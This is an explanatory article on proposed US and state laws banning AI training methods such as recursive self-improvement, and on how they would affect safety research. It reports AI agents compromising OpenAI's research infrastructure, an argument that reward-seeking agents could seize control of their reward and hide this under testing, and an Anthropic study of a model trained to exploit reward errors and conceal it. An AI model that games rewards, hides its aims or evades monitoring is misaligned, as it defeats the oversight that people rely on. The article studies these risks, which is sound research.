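# Legislative bans on AI training methods and their effects on safety research

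## Training methods, safety research and the ways law can restrict them

A legislative ban on an AI training method forbids one way of building AI models, regardless of what the finished models are like. More familiar AI laws set rules for a product or its use. In late 2026, the method that most worries US lawmakers is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Members of Congress have announced bills to stop or pause it.

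Safety researchers, who try to find, measure or reduce the ways AI systems cause harm or escape human control, use some of the training methods that a law might forbid. If a method they use is banned, they may abandon the work, delay it, move it elsewhere or find another method, or the law might not apply to them. Few bans of this kind have been in force long enough to measure their effects, and most of the evidence comes from older restrictions on other sciences, such as stem cell research and nuclear testing. Whether those cases apply to AI depends on which parts of AI development a law can forbid.

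### How developers build a model

A current AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, store what the model has learned, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little training in how to use it. Because pretraining needs so much hardware and data, it is the stage most exposed to rules about either.

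Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the developer rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. The reward may depend on human preferences or on a check that a computer can make, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A law against reinforcement learning would therefore remove a main source of new abilities and a main tool for making models behave well.

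Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can take very little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation spreads the abilities of the best models to others, even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights private, but it cannot directly push the best models further because it needs an existing teacher.

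AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into the next model. This practice, called automated AI research, is the newest part of the process, though it is not a training step. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists what AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) already do: machine learning engineering, writing code for chips, searching for new algorithms, and completing whole projects from first idea to written paper. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

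AI agents do some kinds of research work better than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the harder coding tasks involved in running finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, agents did more in every category of work the company tracked, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output, and people still set the priorities.

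### Recursive self-improvement, full and partial

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a better one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation, including its agents, people, automated tests and data centres, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

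*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a process as recursive when the means of improvement themselves improve. Suppose an agent rewrites a training script a hundred times and keeps whichever version scores best. The script gets better but the agent does not, so it is no better at editing on the hundredth attempt than on the first. If the agent instead edits itself, and each accepted edit produces the agent that makes the next one, gains can compound. *ReSI* (2026) describes a research agent that works this way, and applies a loop of the same general type to safety, with a fixed test that every change must pass.

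In full RSI, a system proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor with no human involvement (Ginns, Preston and Murray, *How to govern self-improving AI*, 2026). Nobody has reported such a system. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that the industry had not reached full RSI and might never do so, and that the largest remaining gap was judgement about which goals to pursue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, for instance because developers could not scale up good feedback fast enough, but adds that weak loops involving people are arguably already running.

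Estimates of how far AI research has been partially automated depend on who does the measuring. Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led about 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. The exact figure warrants some caution because copies of Claude did the grading.

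Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks as an outside evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

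The main difficulty for lawmakers is the gap between full and partial recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Associated Press reported in *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that AI companies disagree about the term, with some counting any feedback from AI into model improvement and others counting only a fully autonomous process. A statute using the broad meaning would cover the daily work of nearly every AI laboratory, including safety teams, while one using the narrow meaning would currently cover nobody.

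### Safety research and the people who do it

Safety research includes several activities that depend on training to different degrees. Researchers test a model by giving it tasks, including dangerous ones in controlled settings, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, in the hope of learning why it produces its outputs. Alignment training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model act as its developers intend.

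Monitoring means watching a model at work and stepping in when it does something harmful. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents inside the company and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human reader.

Some safety researchers study model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving users, so they can study it and test ways to detect it. These researchers have to train models, so a method ban is much more likely to affect them than interpretability researchers, who can often work on a model that someone else has finished.

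Companies do much of this work, since they have the strongest models and the hardware to retrain them. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models and study safeguards. University groups usually work with smaller models or models whose weights are public, and they often rely on public grants. METR is the clearest example of a non-profit doing this work. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although Chan and Huamani note that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the group examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

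That dependence deserves attention. A non-profit that tests unreleased models needs companies to go on building them and to go on opening the door. A ban that never mentions testing could still leave the testers with less to test. (Whether that counts as a loss is another matter. If the dangerous model never exists, nobody needs to examine it.)

### Five legal levers

Legislatures have several ways to restrict a method, and each binds different people.

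A funding bar forbids the use of public money for a line of research but leaves the research legal if someone else pays. It binds public agencies and whoever takes their grants, so in AI it would fall on universities and government institutes. Companies that pay for their own research and non-profits that rely on private donations could ignore it. This makes it a strange fit for AI, where the most powerful models come from private companies.

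An outright prohibition binds everyone in the country that passes it, regardless of who funds their work. Much of its effect depends on who faces the penalty. The Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna planned in September 2026, would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. A researcher who risks prison will probably read an unclear clause more cautiously than a company that risks a fine.

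A moratorium binds the same people as a prohibition, but only until a set date or until a condition is met. Khanna's ban on self-improving models is a moratorium because it would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The condition for lifting a moratorium can matter more than its opening terms, because the restrictions stay in place if the condition is never met.

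A resource cap limits an input to training, most naturally the computing power a developer may use in one training run. It would restrict only developers with enough money to reach it, and most university work would fall far below any plausible cap. Caps also become less effective as methods change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation while the model is in use. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore restrain developers less than it once would have.

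AI companies are discussing a voluntary measure similar to the cap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer could stay under the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable.

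A licence lets those who meet its conditions use the method. The rules are formally the same for every applicant, but a company with a legal department can handle the paperwork, while a group of four academics may not bother to apply. One statute can combine several kinds of restriction. Khanna's bill, for example, would combine a moratorium with licences for training and deployment, and its new agency would concentrate on the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

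### What can happen to restricted research

A university team might be training small models to deceive people, in order to test lie detectors for AI, when a new law forbids this kind of training. The research is lost if the team disbands and nobody else takes up the question. It is delayed if the team puts the project aside for three years and resumes when the law expires. It is displaced if a company hires the team, a laboratory abroad does the same experiment, or the team carries on in secret. If the researchers stay and test their detectors on flaws that arise by accident in ordinary models, they have redirected their effort, which economists would call substitution. The research may also go on unaffected if the law exempts small models.

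Researchers sometimes abandon lawful safety research because they fear or misread a restriction. This chilling effect makes a law's wording an unreliable guide to how much research the law will stop.

OpenAI went through two of these outcomes in the summer of 2026, under rules of its own making. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, which is a delay. On August 7 the company confined its Astra model to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work under study fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation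 to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that the rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. (The percentages fit together because the other models were already using almost three times as much.)

This was a fast, large-scale redirection, but it happened at one company in one week. It also involved chips, which can switch from one model to another far more easily than a person can switch from a method that took years to learn. We cannot tell from this example whether the work on the other models was as valuable as the work it replaced.

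Even so, OpenAI could see where the resources went, which people who study real bans rarely can. They usually have only a count of the research published, and that can mislead badly. In an invented example, researchers in one country publish 100 studies a year using a certain training method. The legislature restricts the method, and the next year they publish 80. The law's effect depends on how many studies they would have published that year without it. If the number would have stayed at 100, the law prevented 20 studies. If the method was catching on and they would have published 130, it prevented 50. If they were already losing interest and would have published 80 anyway, it prevented none.

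The counterfactual is what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from a comparison. Suppose that studies using a restricted method fell from 100 to 80 in a year, while studies using a similar method that stayed legal rose from 200 to 240, an increase of 20 percent. Had the restricted method grown at the same rate, it would have reached 120 studies, so the law seems to have prevented 40.

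But suppose 20 of those 240 studies came from people who switched methods because of the law. Without them, the legal method would have grown by only 10 percent, to 220 studies. The same growth rate would have brought the restricted method to 110 studies, so its shortfall is 30, and 20 of those were replaced by studies using the legal method. Together the two methods produced 320 studies instead of the expected 330. The same year therefore shows a drop of 20 in studies using the restricted method, an apparent shortfall of 40 before accounting for switching, and a net loss of 10. Losing those 10 could still matter if only the restricted method could have answered their questions.

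Baselines are especially likely to mislead in AI because the field moves so fast. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year. A law that halved that pace would have returned the company to its pace of a year earlier, and a before-and-after comparison would have found no effect. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. A legislature that restricted such research without also requiring companies to report on it might never learn which outcome it had caused.

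## What counts as a ban on a training method

Laws on AI development differ most in what a prosecutor has to prove. The prosecutor must show how the developer made the model under a method ban, what the model can do under a capability ban, what the developer meant the model for under a purpose ban, and how much computing power or money the developer used under a resource cap.

Suppose companies in Boston and Austin release chatbots that behave identically, but the Boston company used a forbidden form of reinforcement learning and the Austin company used permitted methods. A method ban would penalise only the Boston company. A capability ban would treat the companies alike because their chatbots can do the same things. A purpose ban on companion chatbots could apply to the Austin company alone if it set out to build a companion for lonely people, while the Boston company set out to build a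 general assistant and its chatbot happened to be good at companionship. A resource cap would depend only on the size of each training run.

Few bills fit one of these descriptions completely. Some combine two or three, and sponsors occasionally describe one kind of ban when the bill contains another.

### Bills against self-improvement

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the closest thing in Congress to a ban on a training method. Stan reports that it would bar models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Stan mentions no criminal penalty for running a self-improvement loop inside a laboratory, but a prosecutor might argue that using the resulting model in-house counts as deploying it without authorisation.

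When Stan wrote on 29 September 2026, Khanna had not introduced the bill and had shared only a summary, with the broadcaster CNBC. The hardest question is whether a loop still counts as self-improvement when people take part in it, and that can't be settled from a summary. The words "on their own" clearly apply to a model that rewrites its shutdown controls, but whether they also limit the ban on recursive self-improvement depends on the bill's wording, which the public has not seen.

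California has a bill of the same type. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) likewise describes a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". McNerney's bill is probably the one that Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists as SB 11 and calls "an outright moratorium". None of the three sources gives the length of the pause, the penalty or the definition of self-improvement, so it is not yet clear which training methods the bill would ban.

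A bill can also regulate recursive self-improvement without banning it. California's AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would treat it as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess and address that risk before using a model internally or releasing it, and the state's emergency services office could order them to suspend a model's training, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A company could therefore run a self-improvement loop under AB 1 unless ordered to stop, whereas McNerney's bill would make it unlawful to start one.

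### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, centres on a capability ban. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Neither definition depends on how the system was built.

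People who violate the prohibitions or try to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

The summary's main definition doesn't specify which humans a system has to match, which matters to a developer facing 20 years in prison. Today's best models already come close to the average adult across a broad range of written tasks, and arguably do better, but they fall short of the leading expert in many fields.

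The full text, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, goes further than the headline definition. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, inside a company or outside it. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

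Schlangen's main criticism is that this list covers models already in use. The best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. The bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, so it could apply even if "automate" means doing all of the research, which no laboratory has reported. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. A court would probably find that the bill covers the strongest current models.

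Whether that is a flaw depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders and Casar also propose to pause advanced AI development until a regulator exists, so they may be content to outlaw today's most advanced models. A ban this broad is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, because many ordinary chatbots can deceive people if a user asks them to play a part, and the text as Schlangen describes it has no minimum size. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a developer could commit a crime without intending to build a banned system. This matters when the ban depends on a model's abilities, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

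The precursor list also makes it harder to distinguish a capability ban from a method ban. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. It restricts the method indirectly, by outlawing every system that could carry it out. A laboratory whose staff did all their research by hand would still break the law if it possessed a model capable of doing that research.

The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill. If the skinny bill reuses that bill's precursor list, it will again ban capabilities, even though it is described as a ban on a method.

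### California's cap on research computing

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as McNerney's bill. Becker has a similar aim, but his bill would limit recursive self-improvement rather than stop it. "We have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back," he said of the practice, as quoted in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

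Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the closest public reading of the bill's text in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they are blunt about the bill's faults.

SB 27 would impose two limits on "very large frontier developers" from 1 April 2027. These are companies that have spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computing power and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (the individual calculations a computer performs during training). The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of targeted laboratories at five.

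One provision of the bill would cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Because the cap is a share rather than a fixed amount, the computing power allowed for research would rise as a company added chips. If the legislature chose 30 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 of them for research. If it bought 100,000 more and assigned 70,000 of the new ones to customers, it could use 60,000 for research. The cap would slow research immediately, but a company could offset this over time by expanding.

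The other limit is a deployment lag. For a set period after a change to a frontier model's weights, its developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. The developer could still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of this period blank too. The lag restricts a particular use of AI in building AI, so it is a short method ban that restarts with each new model. Until the period ends, the company's researchers would have to use an older model for the restricted work.

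In Lifland and colleagues' reading, the cap on research computing and the delay on internal use start on 1 April without any decision by the emergency services office, and the office's power to impose other limits, including a minimum share of computing for safety, begins in July 2027. Newsweek instead describes the cap and the delay as limits the office would have the power to impose. It correctly says that the companies' monthly reports on computing would be independently verified, but verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

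The penalties under SB 27 are civil. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of global annual revenue if that is higher. This percentage is blank as well. The federal Sanders–Casar bill includes prison sentences, and it defines much less precisely which companies it covers.

Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could avoid them by doing its research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues think that progress in algorithms is probably already fast enough for a newly trained model under the threshold to beat a larger model that is several months old. If they are right, a company could avoid the lag with little loss of capability, or even with a gain. They also worry that a start-up, which would be free of both limits, could do research with a large developer's newest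 model and that the developer would end up with the results. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislature begins work on these bills in earnest on 4 January 2027. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports SB 27 and is a sponsor of AB 1.

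A federal law could override any of these state rules. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to audits, or face civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft by early December.

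Under that draft, McNerney's pause and Becker's cap would be most at risk of being overridden, because both regulate development directly. A state law on how people may use or sell a finished model would be more likely to survive. A legislature that expected the federal draft to pass might therefore rewrite a ban on training as a ban on deployment, whether or not that was the better policy.

### Purposes and foreign copying

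Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 is the clearest recent example of a purpose ban. As introduced, the bill would make it a crime to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation, or to act as a companion. The offence would be a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee. The ban would cover every training technique, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when a developer used it for a prohibited purpose. The same techniques would remain legal for training a chatbot to file insurance claims.

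A purpose ban can be as broad as a badly drafted method ban. Developers of general assistants train them to respond kindly to people in distress, knowing that many users will talk about grief or loneliness. Under the introduced text, a prosecutor could describe this as training AI to give emotional support. The word "knowingly" offers little protection to a developer that has read its users' feedback.

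The BLADE Act, which concerns distillation, targets foreign entities. American companies distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a law aimed at foreign copying would not stop them. Because such a law depends on who uses the method and on whose model, it is closer to a trade restriction than to a judgement that distillation is dangerous in itself. Its effects would be weak evidence of how a general ban on distillation might affect American research.

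### The case for banning a method

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, gives a reason why a capability ban might fail, even when the worry is what a dangerous model might do. The paper is about long-term planning agents, which are systems built to choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Its main example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long time.

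They argue that developers intend an agent to earn reward by doing its task well, but a sufficiently capable agent could earn more by taking control of whatever delivers the reward and preventing people from interfering. This would hardly be worth the trouble over a single minute, but over years, securing the reward permanently could be worth a great deal to the agent, and human control would be an obstacle.

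Testing would not reliably reveal the problem, because an agent able to carry out such a plan might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might have to give it a real opportunity to carry out the plan, which would be dangerous. The paper concludes that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

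This is a strong argument for regulating the method if its premise about testing holds. To enforce a capability ban, someone has to establish what a model can do. If a model can perform below its ability in tests, the ban fails for the models it was meant to cover. Regulators could instead use the developer's records to check the length of the tasks in a training run, even before the model exists.

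Even so, the proposal is only partly a method ban, because it also uses a resource threshold. It is not meant to outlaw small long-planning agents, such as a program that learns a board game. Regulators would estimate the resources needed to build an agent with dangerous abilities, and restrict long-planning agents above that level. The threshold would therefore depend on a judgement about capability.

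Changes in the industry have also made the proposal's scope harder to define. In 2024 most commercial chatbots answered one message at a time, and long-term planning agents could be treated as a fairly distinct class. By late 2026 agents that work for hours were central products of the leading companies, and OpenAI was measuring its agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Whether the proposal covers these agents depends on what counts as a long period. A threshold of several hours would cover much of the industry, while one of several years might cover no one, even though an agent could do serious damage in a week. Supporters can fairly reply that the industry has moved towards what they warned about, which may vindicate the warning, but a legislature would still have to set a specific threshold.

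### Four ordinary set-ups

The table applies the reported terms of three bills to four arrangements that developers commonly use. Each entry gives the most likely reading of the bill's text for an American company large enough for SB 27 to cover.

| Set-up | Khanna's planned ban | Sanders–Casar bill | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes its successor's training code and a person approves each change | Unclear | Illegal | Illegal during the lag, then legal within the cap |
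| One model grades another's answers during training | Probably legal | Illegal if either model has a listed trait | Probably illegal during the lag, unless the grading serves safety |
| A model is retrained nightly on its own outputs | Illegal if the model keeps improving | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Legal within the cap, but the lag restarts every night |
| A small model is distilled from a large one | Probably legal | Illegal if either model has a listed trait | Legal within the cap, and the small model may be exempt |

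Lawmakers mainly have in mind models that write training code, but these are hard to classify when a person approves each change. If self-improvement counts only when no person is involved, a company can avoid Khanna's ban by having one employee approve the changes. If it counts even with human approval, the ban covers the daily work of the leading laboratories. The other two bills apply whether or not a person checks the work. Sanders–Casar covers any model capable of doing it, and SB 27 prohibits developers from using a new model to automate frontier research.

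Grading by AI models can amount to self-improvement, though few people would call it that because the grader writes no code and designs no experiments. Reinforcement learning requires someone or something to score the answers, and a model is cheaper and faster than a person. If each newly trained model becomes the grader for the next, and better graders produce better models, the company has a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Under SB 27, a developer could use a new model during the lag to reward another model for refusing to help with weapons, since that serves safety, but probably not to reward it for correct mathematics. The legality of the same training method would therefore depend on its purpose.

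Nightly retraining sounds the most like a machine improving itself, but it can be mundane. A firm might retrain its customer service model each night on transcripts of calls that ended well. If the model improves, its calls provide better training data for the next night, so the process is literally recursive. If the firm instead retrains on every call, the model will tend to get worse. A ban on self-improvement would therefore apply to the firm only if it selected its training data carefully.

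SB 27's waiting period restarts whenever a model's weights change. If a developer updated a frontier model every night, the period would never end, so the developer could keep selling the model but never use it for automated research. It's unclear whether the drafters intended this. The rule might discourage continuous training, or it might lead companies to freeze a copy of the model and wait until that copy qualifies.

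Distillation would usually escape a ban on self-improvement, because the small model is usually less capable than the large one. Under Sanders–Casar, a company would break the law by possessing a large model with a listed trait, and the small model would also be illegal if it kept the trait. Under SB 27, a company might get round the law by distilling its newest large model into one below 10^25 operations and using the small model for research straight away. How well this worked would depend on whether the state counted the large model's computing towards the small model's total, and on how much ability the small model kept.

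Tennessee's bill, as introduced, would allow all four set-ups for an insurance chatbot and forbid all four for a companion chatbot. The BLADE Act could apply only to distillation, and only if a foreign entity were involved. The proposal in *Science* would apply to the coding model if its developer had trained it on long enough tasks with enough resources. Distillation is harder for the proposal to cover, because a small model that learns to imitate a long-planning agent may plan in much the same way even though nobody trained it to pursue a reward over a long period. A ban that covered only the original training would not apply to the small model.

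### Why methods are hard to define in law

Recursion is a feature of a series of models, but an inspector usually sees only one training run. A run in which AI writes most of the code looks the same whether the process stops there or continues for ten generations. The process becomes recursive only when the new model helps build the next one and does so better than its predecessor did. A legislature can ban the first step, which means banning ordinary automated research, or it can wait until the cycle has repeated, when the more capable model that the law was meant to prevent already exists.

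Proving an improvement is also difficult. A ban on recursive self-improvement forbids AI systems from building more capable successors, so enforcers have to measure capability. A new model may be better at coding but worse at translation. Even when it is better at everything, the company can attribute the gain to its human staff, more chips or better data. METR's evaluators had weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and could still give only a wide range for the company's speedup. A prosecutor would usually have less access and need a firmer answer.

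Drafters could make human involvement the test to avoid measurement, but involvement comes in degrees. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If they spent no more hours on review than before, each line would get an eighth of the attention, and the company could still truthfully say that a person had approved every change. A statute could require "meaningful" approval, but people would then dispute what "meaningful" means. A strict rule, such as a minimum review time per change, would be easier to enforce, but reviewers could easily satisfy it by leaving a window open.

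Broad wording fails for a different reason. Developers automated parts of AI research long before anyone feared losing control of it, and for more than a decade they have used programs that try hundreds of training settings and keep the best. These programs "accelerate" AI research, but nobody regards them as dangerous. A definition wide enough to cover every future form of automated research will probably cover them too, unless the drafters add a threshold.

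Thresholds and narrow wording go out of date. Suppose a legislature worried about reinforcement learning in 2022 had banned training on human ratings, then the best-known way to improve a chatbot. Developers could have switched to ratings from other models, or to automatic checks of whether code runs and calculations are correct. Those checks now drive much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The law would have remained in force without stopping reinforcement learning. SB 27's threshold of 10^25 operations has the same weakness, and according to Lifland and colleagues, it may be out of date before the law takes effect.

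Legislatures can let an agency revise the definition. Khanna's proposed agency would approve particular activities, and California's emergency services office would adjust its caps every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal. An agency can keep the definition current far better than a legislature can by writing it into a statute, but the revisions make it harder to plan more than a quarter ahead. A doctoral student choosing a three-year project would have to guess what the agency will permit in the third year, and a cautious supervisor might advise against the whole area.

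Enforcement also depends on what evidence regulators can get. Outside testers can examine what a released model does, and regulators can check a company's chip purchases and electricity bills, but a finished model carries few reliable traces of how its developers trained it. To enforce a method ban, the state needs training logs, inspectors inside the company or employees willing to report violations. Without these, the ban would mainly bind developers who publish their methods, and university researchers publish far more of theirs than companies do.

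## When safety research needs the banned method

Many objectors to method bans make a dual-use argument, which concerns a technique with both protective and dangerous uses. They argue that some safety research has to use the method it studies, and that a law cannot cleanly separate this use from others, so a ban on the method will reduce safety research.

OpenAI made a version of this argument in September 2026, when it pointed out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but it added that this was no reason to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its chief scientist, Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). So someone can accept the argument and still want limits on the method. The case for a ban depends largely on how much safety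 research it would stop, and on whether that research would be worth more than the danger the ban would prevent.

### AI agents as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do one kind of safety research by themselves. They chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Public tests already existed for each fault.

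Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote up the plan, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It then saw how every method ranked and tried again. The researchers held back one test for each fault to check whether a model had really changed or had only learned to do well on the tests the agents knew about.

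For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-back test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field and were given up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

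The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and a human researcher $150, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

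A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to a law against RSI. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples, and the retrained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. One commercial model helped to build another, which is what the sponsors of these bills are worried about, although the aim was to improve the model's behaviour rather than its ability.

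The study shows that agents can do this work cheaply, which doesn't mean that safety research needs automation. People were fixing sycophancy and jailbreaks before agents could help. For automated alignment research, the dual-use argument can probably establish at most that a ban would make such fixes slower and more expensive.

### Research that cannot avoid the method

The case is stronger for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the flaw then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed.

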